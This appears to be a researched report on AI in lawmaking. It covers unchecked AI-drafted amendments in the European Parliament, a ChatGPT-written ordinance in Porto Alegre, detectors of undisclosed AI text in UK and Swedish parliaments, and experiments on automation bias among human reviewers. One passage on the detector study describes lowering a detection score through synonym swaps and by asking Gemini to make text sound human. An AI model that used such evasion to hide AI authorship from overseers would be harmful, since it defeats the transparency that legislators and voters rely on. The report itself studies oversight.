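When an MEP's office uses AI to write amendments and tables them without checking, the extra work falls on lawyers, translators and other members. An assistant who does this with 20 amendments saves perhaps a day. Other public bodies face the same imbalance. Researchers at the Hertie School and the Centre for the Governance of AI found 84 cases in 11 countries in which public bodies or credible observers attributed a surge in requests to AI, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with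 AI generated communications*. The cases include civil court claims and requests for official information. They rest on what those bodies and observers believed, which is weaker evidence than a measured share of AI-written requests.

Some members may want to create extra work. The Italian Senate named the misuse of AI for procedural obstruction as one risk in its reply to COSAC. A language model can phrase the same proposal in hundreds of ways, so a tool that counts shared words would miss many more duplicates than among amendments made from templates, like those of 2015.

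### Different rules for staff and members

The Parliament's staff have had rules on AI since 2024. They must mark any material they produce or modify with AI as "AI-assisted" and may not enter sensitive information into AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Parliament has not been immune to AI slop*. Le Monde Informatique reports that the administration is now revising these rules.

MEPs can table an amendment, submit a question or give a speech without disclosing that they used AI to help write it. If an official uses AI to prepare a note for a member, the note needs a label, but the member can turn it into an amendment without labelling the amendment.

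Metsola argued that the public should know when AI has played a part, because voters must be able to hold lawmakers to account. Brando Benifei, an MEP who led the Parliament's work on the EU's AI Act, said members "must lead by example" as the act's transparency rules begin to apply.

Disclosure would also help reviewers, up to a point. If members labelled 100 out of 1,000 amendments, lawyers could start with those. If they labelled 900, perhaps because they had used AI to correct the grammar, the label would hardly narrow the search. A more useful label would state what the AI did, such as choosing the legal references, and whether anyone opened the laws it cited. Some members would leave the label off, and undisclosed AI text is hard to detect.

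The administration plans new guidelines and will soon present them to the Parliament's leadership. Stanciuc (2026), in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*, reports the principles behind them, which are that members should disclose their use of AI, keep sensitive files out of public tools, and verify the results before sending them on.

Only the last of these deals directly with faulty amendments, and offices will differ in how well they can follow it. An assistant without legal training can confirm on EUR-Lex that a law exists, but may see the words "dangerous product" in Article 12 of the toy example and conclude that the citation is fine. Unless the guidelines explain what checking involves and who can help, even careful offices may do only the easy checks and believe they have finished.

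A binding duty for members would probably require a change to the Parliament's Rules of Procedure, which would go through the constitutional affairs committee. Under the EU treaties, such a change needs a majority of all members, or 361 out of 720. The November resolution received 405 votes, but members may be less willing to support a labelling duty like Chile's that applies to their own work.

The resolution also proposed a European Parliament AI observatory to support committees. Its tasks would include evaluating AI-related laws after they take effect and analysing the impact of AI on democratic processes. The Brussels Times does not list checking amendments among its tasks. The observatory would have to be budget-neutral, so any lawyers assigned to it would presumably come from elsewhere in the administration.

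### EPGenAI Hub and what it leaves unsolved

The Parliament is also building its own AI platform, EPGenAI Hub, so that members and staff can work on sensitive texts without pasting them into public chatbots. In July the Parliament was testing the platform and hoped to begin the rollout as early as September, but press reports in early November still described it as under development.

TechRadar lists Meta's Llama, Mistral Small, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and ChatGPT, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet among the models. It reports that hosting is partly on the Parliament's own infrastructure and partly external. Stanciuc reports that the hub runs on the Parliament's own systems and is for sensitive work, while commercial tools remain available for less sensitive tasks.

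Hosting an approved AI tool on the Parliament's own servers helps protect confidential drafts, such as a compromise between political groups that could damage negotiations if it leaked. It also makes a ban on public tools easier to follow. But a secure server does not make a model's answers more accurate. A model that misinterprets Article 12 as allowing bans will give the same wrong answer on any server. Security alone also does not prevent invented references, misused laws or clashes with the rest of a bill.

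If the Parliament uses models run on its own machines for confidential drafts, the legal help on those drafts could be slightly less accurate, because such models are often smaller than the best commercial ones. Members may also trust an answer more because it comes from an official platform.

However, the hub would be a good place for better checks. Developers could connect it to EUR-Lex, so that each answer shows the current text of the law beside the claim. This would prevent many invented references and make misused laws easier to spot. Developers could also have the model reread the whole bill before an amendment leaves the platform. It is unclear whether the Parliament plans any of this. The checks would not cover members who use ChatGPT on a personal phone.

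### Why members use AI

Barry Andrews, an Irish MEP, sees obvious evidence of AI use throughout the Parliament and told reporters, "I fully understand given our workload." But he prefers not to hand over to AI what he calls the "core democratic functions" that voters elected members to perform.

The benefits are probably largest for small offices. A member with two or three assistants may have to follow several bills at once, while a large political group can draw on specialised advisers. Without AI, an office that has no lawyer may have to rely on a lobby group's draft, which may be legally flawless but serve the lobby's interests. AI can also help members who work in a second language put their ideas into the formal style that EU law requires. Even an amendment with a faulty cross-reference presents an idea for debate, and lawyers can often correct the wording.

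AI advice can also help members question their own institution's lawyers. The advice in Chiocchetti's example was wrong, but another member may use AI to find a real mistake in an official opinion. Nobody has published a count of how often members' AI research is right, and conference speakers are less likely to mention cases where the advice was good.

For these reasons, few people in the debate want a ban. Metsola accepts that AI can help draft amendments (Kitson, 2026, *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*). Chiocchetti wants MEPs to keep drafting and reviewing laws themselves but supports using AI to sort through thousands of amendments. The Italian Chamber's draft guidelines for its members treat AI as useful for drafting legislation, provided that it never replaces human judgement (Il Sole 24 Ore, *Human oversight and content creators always remaining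 responsible for content*).

It is harder to say where help ends. In June 2026 an MEP from the Irish party Fianna Fáil proposed guidelines that restrict the use of AI for deciding how to vote, drafting speeches and writing parliamentary questions, but allow it to "assist" in drafting questions and amendments (The Irish Times, *Fianna Fáil MEP proposes AI guidelines restricting use in speeches and policy*, 2026). If a parliamentary assistant asks AI for five possible questions, picks one and changes a few words, the AI could be said either to have written the question or to have assisted with it.

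A practical test is whether somebody in the office can explain what the amendment would change and has read the laws it cites. An office that fails this test could consult the Parliament's lawyers before tabling the text. The lawyers could then spend half an hour on advice instead of two days on refutation, and the member could still change the amendment without having to retract it in public.

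## An ordinance written by ChatGPT in Porto Alegre, and the search for undisclosed AI text

Committee chairs in the European Parliament suspected that chatbots had written some amendments. But in October 2023, councillors in Porto Alegre, a city in southern Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance without suspecting that ChatGPT had drafted it.

### From one sentence to a law

Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor, asked ChatGPT in one sentence for a bill banning the municipal water department from charging property owners to replace stolen water meters. The reply took about 15 seconds, according to Scottish Legal News' *Brazil*, and consisted of eight articles and a justification. Rosário's office filed it unchanged on 7 June 2023.

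The justification broke off in mid-sentence because ChatGPT had reached its length limit. According to a Porto Alegre City Council file, the council's drafting section noticed that the text was incomplete, and Rosário's office sent a new justification, also written by ChatGPT. The section then revised the bill. It merged six of the eight articles into one new article of a 1987 law on water services, deleted another, and kept the last, which set the date the law would take effect.

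| Subject | Rosário's request | ChatGPT's draft | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does not pay for the meter | Property owner | Property owner | User of the service |
| Reporting the theft | Not mentioned | Immediately | Immediately |
| Deadline for a new meter | Not mentioned | 30 days | 30 days |
| If the department is late | Not mentioned | No water bill for the time without a meter | No water charge for the time without a meter |
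| If the victim was negligent | Not mentioned | Department may charge for the meter | Department charges only if negligence is proven |
| Further rules | Not mentioned | Department may issue them | Deleted |

Rosário particularly liked the idea of free water when the department is late. "I thought it was a good idea, and I kept it," he said (Global Voices, *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT*, 2024).

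The constitution and justice committee cleared the bill by seven votes to none in August, according to Porto Alegre City Council's *Parecer CCJ* (2023). Rosário, the committee's vice-chair, voted for it. The mayor signed the bill into law on 23 November as Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Lei Complementar nº 993* (2023). Six days later, Rosário revealed on X that he had used ChatGPT to write it.

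He told the Associated Press that the council would not have voted on the proposal if he had revealed its origin earlier. He also wanted to start a debate about AI. The subject was deliberately boring so that the bill would pass easily, according to To Vima's *The City That's Trying to Replace Politicians With Computers*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal. The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, learned of the bill's origin from social media and called it a "dangerous precedent", because more complex laws with other kinds of impact could follow. Sossmeier later told the Associated Press that he had changed his mind.

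### What had gone wrong

The unfinished justification was the only technical malfunction, and a simple completeness check could have caught it. ChatGPT's eight articles cited no invented laws and covered a matter the city may legislate on.

The request itself also had a less obvious fault. Rosário asked for a ban on charging the owner, and ChatGPT wrote one. But the council's chief lawyer explained in Porto Alegre City Council's *Parecer Prévio nº 713/23* (2023) that the user of the service has a duty to look after the meter and is normally responsible for it. The user may be a tenant, and under ChatGPT's draft the department could have argued that it was still free to charge tenants. The drafting section had already replaced "owner" with "user" when the lawyer wrote this, although it described its work as correcting the spelling and improving the legislative technique. Staff who knew the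 existing law had fixed a fault in the request without knowing that an AI system was involved.

Nobody corrected the justification. In the bill as filed, *PLCL Nº 010/23* (Rosário, 2023), it follows ChatGPT's text almost word for word and states that the department is responsible for the security of the meter. The chief lawyer cited three court decisions for the opposite view, but added that the council could transfer the responsibility by law. The bill therefore moved a cost from the victims of theft to the department, and so probably to everyone who pays for water, but a councillor who read only the justification might think it confirmed a duty the department already had.

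Read literally, the deadline also means that a household that gets its new meter on day 30 can still be billed for the time it had no meter, while one that gets it on day 31 owes nothing for the whole period. A day's delay could cost the department a month's revenue from that customer. This may be a sensible way to make the department hurry, but it is a policy choice Rosário had not asked for.

The chief lawyer and the committee considered only whether the council could lawfully pass the bill. The councillors had to decide whether it should pass, without knowing that the sponsor had asked for only one of its provisions.

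### Whether authorship matters

One view is that a text's origin does not matter if members read it and vote on it. Few politicians write their own bills, and Rosário pointed out that councillors often copy a similar law from another city. People make mistakes too. The chief lawyer and the committee cite different articles of the city's basic law, 225 and 255, for what seems to be the same point about water services, so one number is probably a typing error. The reviewers also improved ChatGPT's draft without knowing its source, which suggests that good review does not always require knowing it.

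Rabanos and Spaić (2026) defend a philosophical version of this view in *The Death of the Legal Author*. Many legal theorists hold that a law must express the intention of an authority that made it. Rabanos and Spaić argue that law does not need an intention behind its creation, because ChatGPT has no intentions but can still produce legal text that people can interpret and apply. A critic could reply that the councillors supplied the intention when they voted. The ordinance is valid law either way, but its validity doesn't settle how carefully somebody should have checked it.

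The opposing view is that a text's origin changes what reviewers need to check. If Rosário had copied another city's ordinance, staff could have looked up how it worked there and whether that city's water law differed. ChatGPT's draft had no such precedent. A human drafter could also have explained why the deadline was 30 days and what counts as negligence. The law lets the department charge a user who failed to take "adequate" security measures, but does not define them. If the department decides that an unlocked meter box is negligent, many victims could still have to pay. Reviewers who knew that ChatGPT had added this exception would have had good reason to ask Rosário whether he wanted it.

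The first view is right about whether the law is valid, but the second is more useful to a reviewer with limited time. Disclosing the use of AI does not necessarily stop a bill from progressing, though Rosário feared it would. Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, used ChatGPT in early 2023 to help draft a bill on AI and said so in the text. According to Rabanos and Spaić, a committee held a hearing on it that July, though a bill about AI was an unusually natural place to try this.

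### The search for AI text in two parliaments

If members do not disclose their use of AI, a parliament might try to detect it. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) tried this on 4,209 written statements to the UK Parliament from January 2021 to April 2026, and on 13,565 motions, which are members' proposals, to the Swedish Riksdag from autumn 2021 to April 2026. UK written statements normally come from ministers, so the British figures reflect AI use in government departments more than among ordinary MPs. The study excluded speeches, but Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) presented the results as a share of speeches.

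To train the detector, the researchers took 1,400 older texts in each language, nearly all from 2014 to 2020, when politicians almost certainly did not use language models. Gemini summarised each text and then wrote a new one from the summary, except for half of the English texts, where OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote the new version. This gave the researchers human and AI texts on the same subjects.

The detector gives a weight to each word and each pair of neighbouring words. The starting weight is:

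weight = (uses in AI texts − uses in human texts) ÷ (uses in AI texts + uses in human texts)

A word that occurs 30 times in the AI texts and 10 times in the human texts starts with a weight of 20/40, or 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes. To classify a new text, the detector adds up the weights of its words and pairs, plus a constant, and labels the text as AI if the total is zero or more.

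Users can inspect these weights to help them understand a mistake. One AI-written sentence about foreign policy scored 13.6. Replacing "United Kingdom" with "UK", which human authors use more often, lowered the score to 8.8, and swapping several other words for synonyms reduced it to 2.9. When the researchers asked Gemini to make the sentence sound more human, the score fell to about −0.3, low enough to pass as human.

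The detector was right about 95% of single paragraphs of known origin in English and 97% in Swedish. It wrongly labelled 6.2% of human paragraphs as AI in English and 4.3% in Swedish. If these errors are independent, a human-written English statement of 12 paragraphs is more likely than not to have at least one labelled as AI. Suvanto and colleagues therefore ignored very short paragraphs and counted longer ones only if their scores were far enough from zero for the detector to be right at least 98% of the time.

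They classified each document twice, first as a whole and then paragraph by paragraph.

| Documents | Period | Whole text labelled AI | At least one paragraph labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK statements | 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| | 2022 | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| | 2023 | 0.1% | 4.4% |
| | 2024 | 0.3% | 6.1% |
| | 2025 | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| | January–April 2026 | 2.1% | 15.5% |
| Swedish motions | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
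| | 2022–23 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| | 2023–24 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| | 2024–25 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| | 2025–26 | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The first row for each country is a baseline. ChatGPT did not come out until the end of November 2022, so the detections in those rows are presumably false alarms. They include only one whole text in each country. None of the documents disclosed any use of AI.

The increase since then is too large for baseline errors to explain, but the exact shares are less certain. The UK paragraph figure rose from 2.4% to 3.5% between 2021 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT existed, so other factors, such as new subjects or a change in official style, can also raise the number of detections. The 2026 jump in whole British texts flagged as AI depends on very few documents, since 2.1% of four months' output is only five or six if ministers made statements at their usual rate. The two countries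 are also hard to compare, because Sweden has the higher share of whole texts flagged as AI and the UK has the higher share of texts with at least one AI paragraph.

### Why a detection does not prove that a member used AI

A detector can accurately estimate the share of AI texts in a large collection and still be wrong about many of the texts it flags. In a hypothetical example, members submit 2,000 texts, 100 of them written by AI, and the detector flags 90% of the AI texts and 5% of the human texts.

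| | Written by AI | Written by people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 95 | 185 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 1,805 | 1,815 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Bayes' rule gives the probability that AI wrote a flagged text:

P(AI | flagged) = P(flagged | AI) × P(AI) ÷ [P(flagged | AI) × P(AI) + P(flagged | human) × P(human)]

= 0.90 × 0.05 ÷ (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.49

If a parliament accused the sponsors of all 185 flagged texts, 95 of the accusations would be wrong. The detector wrongly flags only 5% of human texts, but there are 19 times as many human texts as AI texts, so these errors outnumber the 90 AI texts it correctly flags.

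The parliament can still estimate the share of AI texts, because it can correct for errors in the total without knowing which flags are wrong:

share of AI texts = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

= (0.0925 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05

This gives the correct answer of 5%. In practice, chance would move the estimate by about one percentage point either way. The false alarm rate also has to be accurate. If it had risen to 6% unnoticed, the detector would flag 204 texts and the estimate would be 6.1%.

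In the real paragraph results, about half of the British statements flagged in 2023 would be false alarms at the 2021 false alarm rate, but only about one in eight of those flagged in 2026, because AI text had become more common. At the 2022 rate, the share for 2026 would be one in five. Flags on whole texts are much more reliable, since they had almost no false alarms in the baseline years. But even a correct flag does not show whether a minister's office used AI to write the policy or to polish the grammar.

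Some writers may also be falsely accused more often than others. Suvanto and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI detectors are biased against neurodivergent writers and people who write in a second language. Careful reading is no substitute for a detector, because in most of the studies they cite, people recognised AI text about as well as they would have by guessing.

### What a clerk can do instead

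Suppose a clerk chooses which of the 2,000 texts get a closer legal review by sending the 185 flagged ones to a lawyer. At 20 minutes each, the review takes 62 hours. The lawyer spends more than half of that time on texts that people wrote, while ten AI texts get no extra attention. AI texts are also not necessarily riskier. One wrong word in a tax exemption written by a person can cost millions, while a motion calling for a national day of cycling can do little legal harm whoever wrote it.

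Detectors are also poorly suited to many amendments because they need a fairly long text. Suvanto and colleagues excluded Swedish motions of under 2,000 characters. The Porto Alegre ordinance, without its justification, would have fallen below that cutoff, as would most of the one-line amendments that the Italian Senate sorts into groups.

The clerk would do better to choose texts for review by their possible legal effect. Provisions that create an exemption, shift a cost, set a penalty or depend on another law are worth a lawyer's time whatever their origin. To avoid accusing anyone, the clerk can also ask every sponsor which provisions they asked for and where the others came from.

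Some sponsors will answer evasively, and Rosário had a reason to. But to explain the negligence exception, he would have needed to know what "adequate" security measures were. If he couldn't say, the drafting section would have had good reason to define the term or remove the exception, without having to find out whether ChatGPT wrote it.

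## Experiments on people who check AI output

Sending the riskiest provisions to a lawyer helps only if the lawyer notices what is wrong with them. Researchers have tested reviewers from benefits offices, banks and personnel departments, and people recruited online, but there appears to be no published experiment with parliamentary staff. How far the results apply to parliaments depends largely on how visible the errors in the experiments were. A clerk can see a stray "not" on the page, but will notice a missing exemption only by opening another document or knowing a rule that the tool did not apply.

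### Policies that take human review for granted

Many governments let officials use algorithms as long as a person oversees the result. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on such oversight and identifies three approaches.

- **Restricting "solely" automated decisions (20 policies).** The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions if the effects are legal or similarly significant.
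- **Stressing human discretion (14 policies).** Canada requires a person to make the final decision where a federal system is likely to have a high impact. Developers of risk scores for US courts emphasise that judges can overrule them.
- **Requiring "meaningful" human input (7 policies).** This generally means that reviewers can disagree with the system, understand how it works and consider other information too.

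Green argues that none of these approaches offers reliable protection. The ban on solely automated decisions is easy to get around, since a clerk who clicks "accept" on 1,000 summaries has technically taken part in each one. Discretion helps only if people use it well. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges often overrule advice to release defendants, and tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. None of the seven policies defines meaningful input precisely, and in several studies explanations of an algorithm's advice led people to trust it more even when it was wrong.

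Part of the problem is automation bias, which takes two forms. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong output despite evidence against it, for instance by accepting a group of amendments that contains both "may" and "may not". They make an error of omission when they fail to act because the system didn't alert them, for instance when staff treat an empty list of similar questions as proof that a question is new. Green cites research showing that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence that the bias persists with newer AI tools, although the bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable users are.

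It is also awkward for an agency to adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. This argument is weaker for parliaments, because much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that a judge can't look up, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A clerk who doubts a summary of an amendment can read the amendment itself. Green also mentions a case where review worked, in which child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores the risk to children.

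Green wants governments to keep human reviewers but to justify both the algorithm and the form of oversight before using either, at least for high-stakes decisions. An agency would first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the task, considering how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs. It would also have to show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm, testing first members of the public and then the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, where city departments need the council's approval before using it.

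This would reverse the burden of proof for a parliament. The House of Commons Table Office currently reports that its similarity feature is helpful. It would instead have to show that staff find more repeated questions with the feature than without it. A small chamber could hardly run two rounds of experiments for every tool, but it could ask a few clerks to check a batch of old amendments whose faults its lawyers already know.

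### Typing errors and errors of rule

The best evidence on which errors reviewers notice comes from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 2,784 people recruited online. Participants saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure that "the AI" had supposedly extracted, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves. Each screen listed the rules for a valid figure, for example that it had to cover the whole company.

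| Type of error in the suggested figure | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| Spelling mistake, such as two digits confused | 82% |
| Real figure from the table, but for the wrong year or type of emission | About 77% |
| Figure that broke one of the listed rules | 31% |

Participants had all the information they needed on the screen. They had to compare a number with a table to catch the first two types of error, but the third required them to understand and apply a rule, which is closer to what a reviewer must do to find a specification fault. Lack of knowledge also led people to reject good output. For one table, the suggested figure was correct, but seeing why required knowledge of emissions accounting, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

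The exact percentages would differ in a parliament. Clerks know their rules better than people recruited online know emissions accounting, but they read longer and harder texts. Each type of error also appeared in very few tables, so one unusually difficult table could greatly affect the result. The pattern is still plausible for legal work, where a wrong article number is easier to spot than a rule that excludes the people it should cover.

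A second reviewer might seem an obvious remedy. If each catches 31% of the rule errors and their mistakes are independent, together they catch:

1 − (0.69 × 0.69) = 0.52, or 52%

But two clerks with the same training will often miss the same rule, so the real gain would probably be smaller. A second reader with different expertise, such as a tax lawyer reading after a committee clerk, would add more.

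Beck and colleagues also asked half the participants to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure. This group made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but it rejected fewer correct figures, so its overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). The effect is small, but it suggests that requiring HUD's lawyers to justify their objections in a spreadsheet would have discouraged some objections. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, so a chamber may be choosing the wrong reviewers if it leaves all the checking to its keenest AI users.

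*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports another experiment, in which participants checking AI-written plans and drafts were generally less accurate when the text contained planted errors than when it was clean. A reviewer who approves everything is right about every clean text, so an office with a fairly good tool can have a high rate of correct approvals and still catch few errors.

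### Benefits staff with AI advice

Work with complicated public rules is closer to what parliamentary staff do. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance so they could control which ones were wrong.

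Caseworkers without the chatbot answered 49% of questions correctly. Those whose chatbot was at least 96% accurate answered 76% correctly, so good advice helped. The results were different for the 35 questions on which some caseworkers received a wrong suggestion.

| Difficulty | Number of questions | Correct answers with no suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
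| Easy | 4 | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 11 | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 20 | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All | 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

The caseworkers were a poor check on the chatbot. When it was wrong, they reached the right answer less than one time in five. Even on the easy questions, which three out of four could answer alone, most people answered incorrectly after seeing a wrong suggestion. There were only four easy questions, so these figures are rough.

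Caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. Those whose chatbot was 80–93% accurate scored 73%, less than if they had simply copied its answers. Caseworkers could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between a chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, which means almost no relationship. Years of experience made little difference to their scores.

Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to use Google, chatbots or other outside help, so they had to rely on memory to spot these errors. A clerk can open the amendment and the law it changes, and should do better if there is time to look things up. The caseworkers typically spent under 40 seconds on a question, with or without the chatbot, and 37% failed a test of whether they were reading carefully. A clerk who approves a summary without opening the amendment is in much the same position.

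Wrong AI advice can also mislead specialists. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read breast scans with what they believed was AI advice. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. It fell less among more experienced radiologists, but it still fell. The paper also describes a study in which recruiters read CVs less carefully and made worse choices with a high-quality AI than with a deliberately imperfect one. If a parliament improves its summarising tool, staff may therefore check less closely for the errors that remain.

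For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a tool for officials who decide unemployment benefit claims. It suggests points to follow up and drafts questions to the claimant or employer, which the official can edit or delete. Civil servants in Colorado tested it in a randomised trial on real past cases. A quality assurance team compared questions from the tool alone, from officials using it and from officials working unaided.

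The officials rated the tool highly, and its questions were much better than those in the historical files. But in the trial, officials who used it did no better and worked no faster than their unaided colleagues, although the tool may have made different officials' work more consistent. A likely reason for the different results is that people take more care in a trial than they can with a normal caseload. The trial included no planted errors, so it can't show how many the officials would have caught. It does show the weakness of two measures that parliaments like to use. User satisfaction, which is one of the Italian Senate's criteria for its grouping tool, and comparison with old files would both have made the Colorado tool look like a success.

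### Reviewers who know about the fault

Reviewers might do better if they were told what was wrong with the system. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant made 12 consecutive choices, each between two applicants for a job or loan. One group of 460 decided alone, 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received them from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

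The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to each characteristic. These professionals still followed its advice as often as the others followed the fair AI. People deciding alone somewhat favoured women, while those using the generic AI favoured men.

Participants in both AI groups ignored much of the advice, although following it would have earned most of them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Participants followed the generic AI more when it matched their own preferences. In interviews afterwards, they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. In a summary for the Commission, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not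 enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

The result is a reason not to rely on general disclaimers, although sorting amendments is different from choosing whom to hire, and clerks don't earn more when a particular amendment succeeds. A notice that "this tool may miss exemptions" describes a fault but doesn't tell a clerk what to do about it. An instruction to open the full text whenever an amendment contains "except", "only" or "does not apply" would be much easier to follow, though it would miss exemptions worded differently.

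### Lawyers and invented cases

Research on lawyers shows more about what happens when nobody checks AI output than about how well lawyers check it. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports over 1,000 court filings that contained fabricated citations, with the number growing each year. Anyone who looked up the cited cases could easily have found the errors, but someone who only read the filing could not. The figure does not show how often lawyers miss such errors, because it excludes filings that a lawyer corrected in time.

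Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could do the checking, using 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. GPT-5 found 84.4% of them but scored only 55.0% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A recall of 0.844 and an F1 of 0.55 give a precision of about 0.41, so a lawyer who checked 100 of the model's warnings would find around 59 false alarms. Newer models probably do better, but all five that the researchers tested struggled with subtle errors.

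Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) noticed the same difference. One asked legal research tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer sounded reasonable and cited a case, but the case did not support it. The lawyer discovered this by reading the case, so the review worked but took up the time the tool was meant to save.

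The study closest to an experiment on parliamentary reading is *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2025), which involved 206 law students. The researchers gave students AI summaries of legal complaints, or complaints with AI highlighting, and concluded that such help can make legal work more efficient. That conclusion is about efficiency, not whether readers notice what a summary omits. Highlighting has one clear advantage here, because the rest of the text stays on the page, where a reader may still come across an exception the AI missed.

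Sometimes the best reviewer of an AI output is the person an error would harm. Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out invented quotations and misstated case outcomes, according to R Street Institute's *Due Processing*. The litigants knew their own cases and had good reason to read closely. A senator whose amendment is about to be dropped is in a similar position. But a parliament can't count on such readers when an error harms only people who are not involved in the proceedings.

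### Whether people and AI do better together

Single experiments can be unusual, so it helps to combine them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, did this with 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which puts different tests on a common scale:

g = (average of the first group − average of the second group) ÷ standard deviation

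The formula also includes a small correction for studies with few participants. People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI scores higher than about 70% of people without it.

But Vaccaro and colleagues found that the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). For example, if an AI alone averaged 80 points on a test with a standard deviation of 20, and people alone averaged less, people using the AI would average 73. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so this finding rests on much less evidence. An earlier analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, found the same pattern.

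A parliament should not conclude that removing the reviewer would be safer. A reviewer who wrongly changes ten subject labels but rescues one exemption from repeal lowers the average score but still does something valuable. The results also vary widely between tasks. AI agents carried out the analysis and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the underlying figures may be wrong.

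Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, which is the more useful finding for parliaments. For example, a tool could group amendments with nearly the same wording, while a clerk reads only the words that differ and decides whether they change the effect. AI explanations were also associated with better results, which conflicts with the studies Green cites. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these comparisons are exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways.

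Not everyone shows automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and cadets at the military academy at West Point in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice. But the experiment covered only errors of commission. It did not measure how often people overlook something because the AI did not mention it, which is the more relevant error when a summary leaves out a condition.

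### A committee clerk on the night before a vote

The experiments differ so much that it is not very useful to ask whether human oversight works in general. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) ask instead what a particular reviewer would need. They propose four conditions, all of them necessary for effective oversight, and test them against the human oversight article of the EU's AI Act.

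A clerk with four hours to check an AI tool's summaries of 300 amendments before a committee vote would have 48 seconds for each. Beck and colleagues' participants spent the same time, on average, on each of their last seven tables. At 20 minutes for a full check, the clerk could examine only 12 summaries.

- **Power to intervene.** The clerk must be able to change what happens, for instance by correcting a summary or sending members the full text. If the papers have already gone out and only the chair can recall them, a clerk who finds an error at midnight may be able to do nothing more than send an email.
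- **Access to the relevant facts.** The clerk needs the amendments and the laws they change, and has to know what the tool tends to miss. With 48 seconds each, the clerk has access to these laws in theory but can't use it.
- **Self-control.** In this context, it means being able to decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who has been at work since eight in the morning may read the two-hundredth summary without taking it in, however conscientious they are.
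- **Fitting intentions.** The clerk has to want to find errors. But the same clerk is probably responsible for getting the papers out on time, and every error found makes that harder. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict. They also warn that people may leave an output alone if they would have to file a report after changing it.

The clerk could get full marks on a test of parliamentary procedure and still fail all four conditions that night. Most of the remedies are outside the clerk's control, because someone else sets the deadline, the staffing and the rules for recalling papers.

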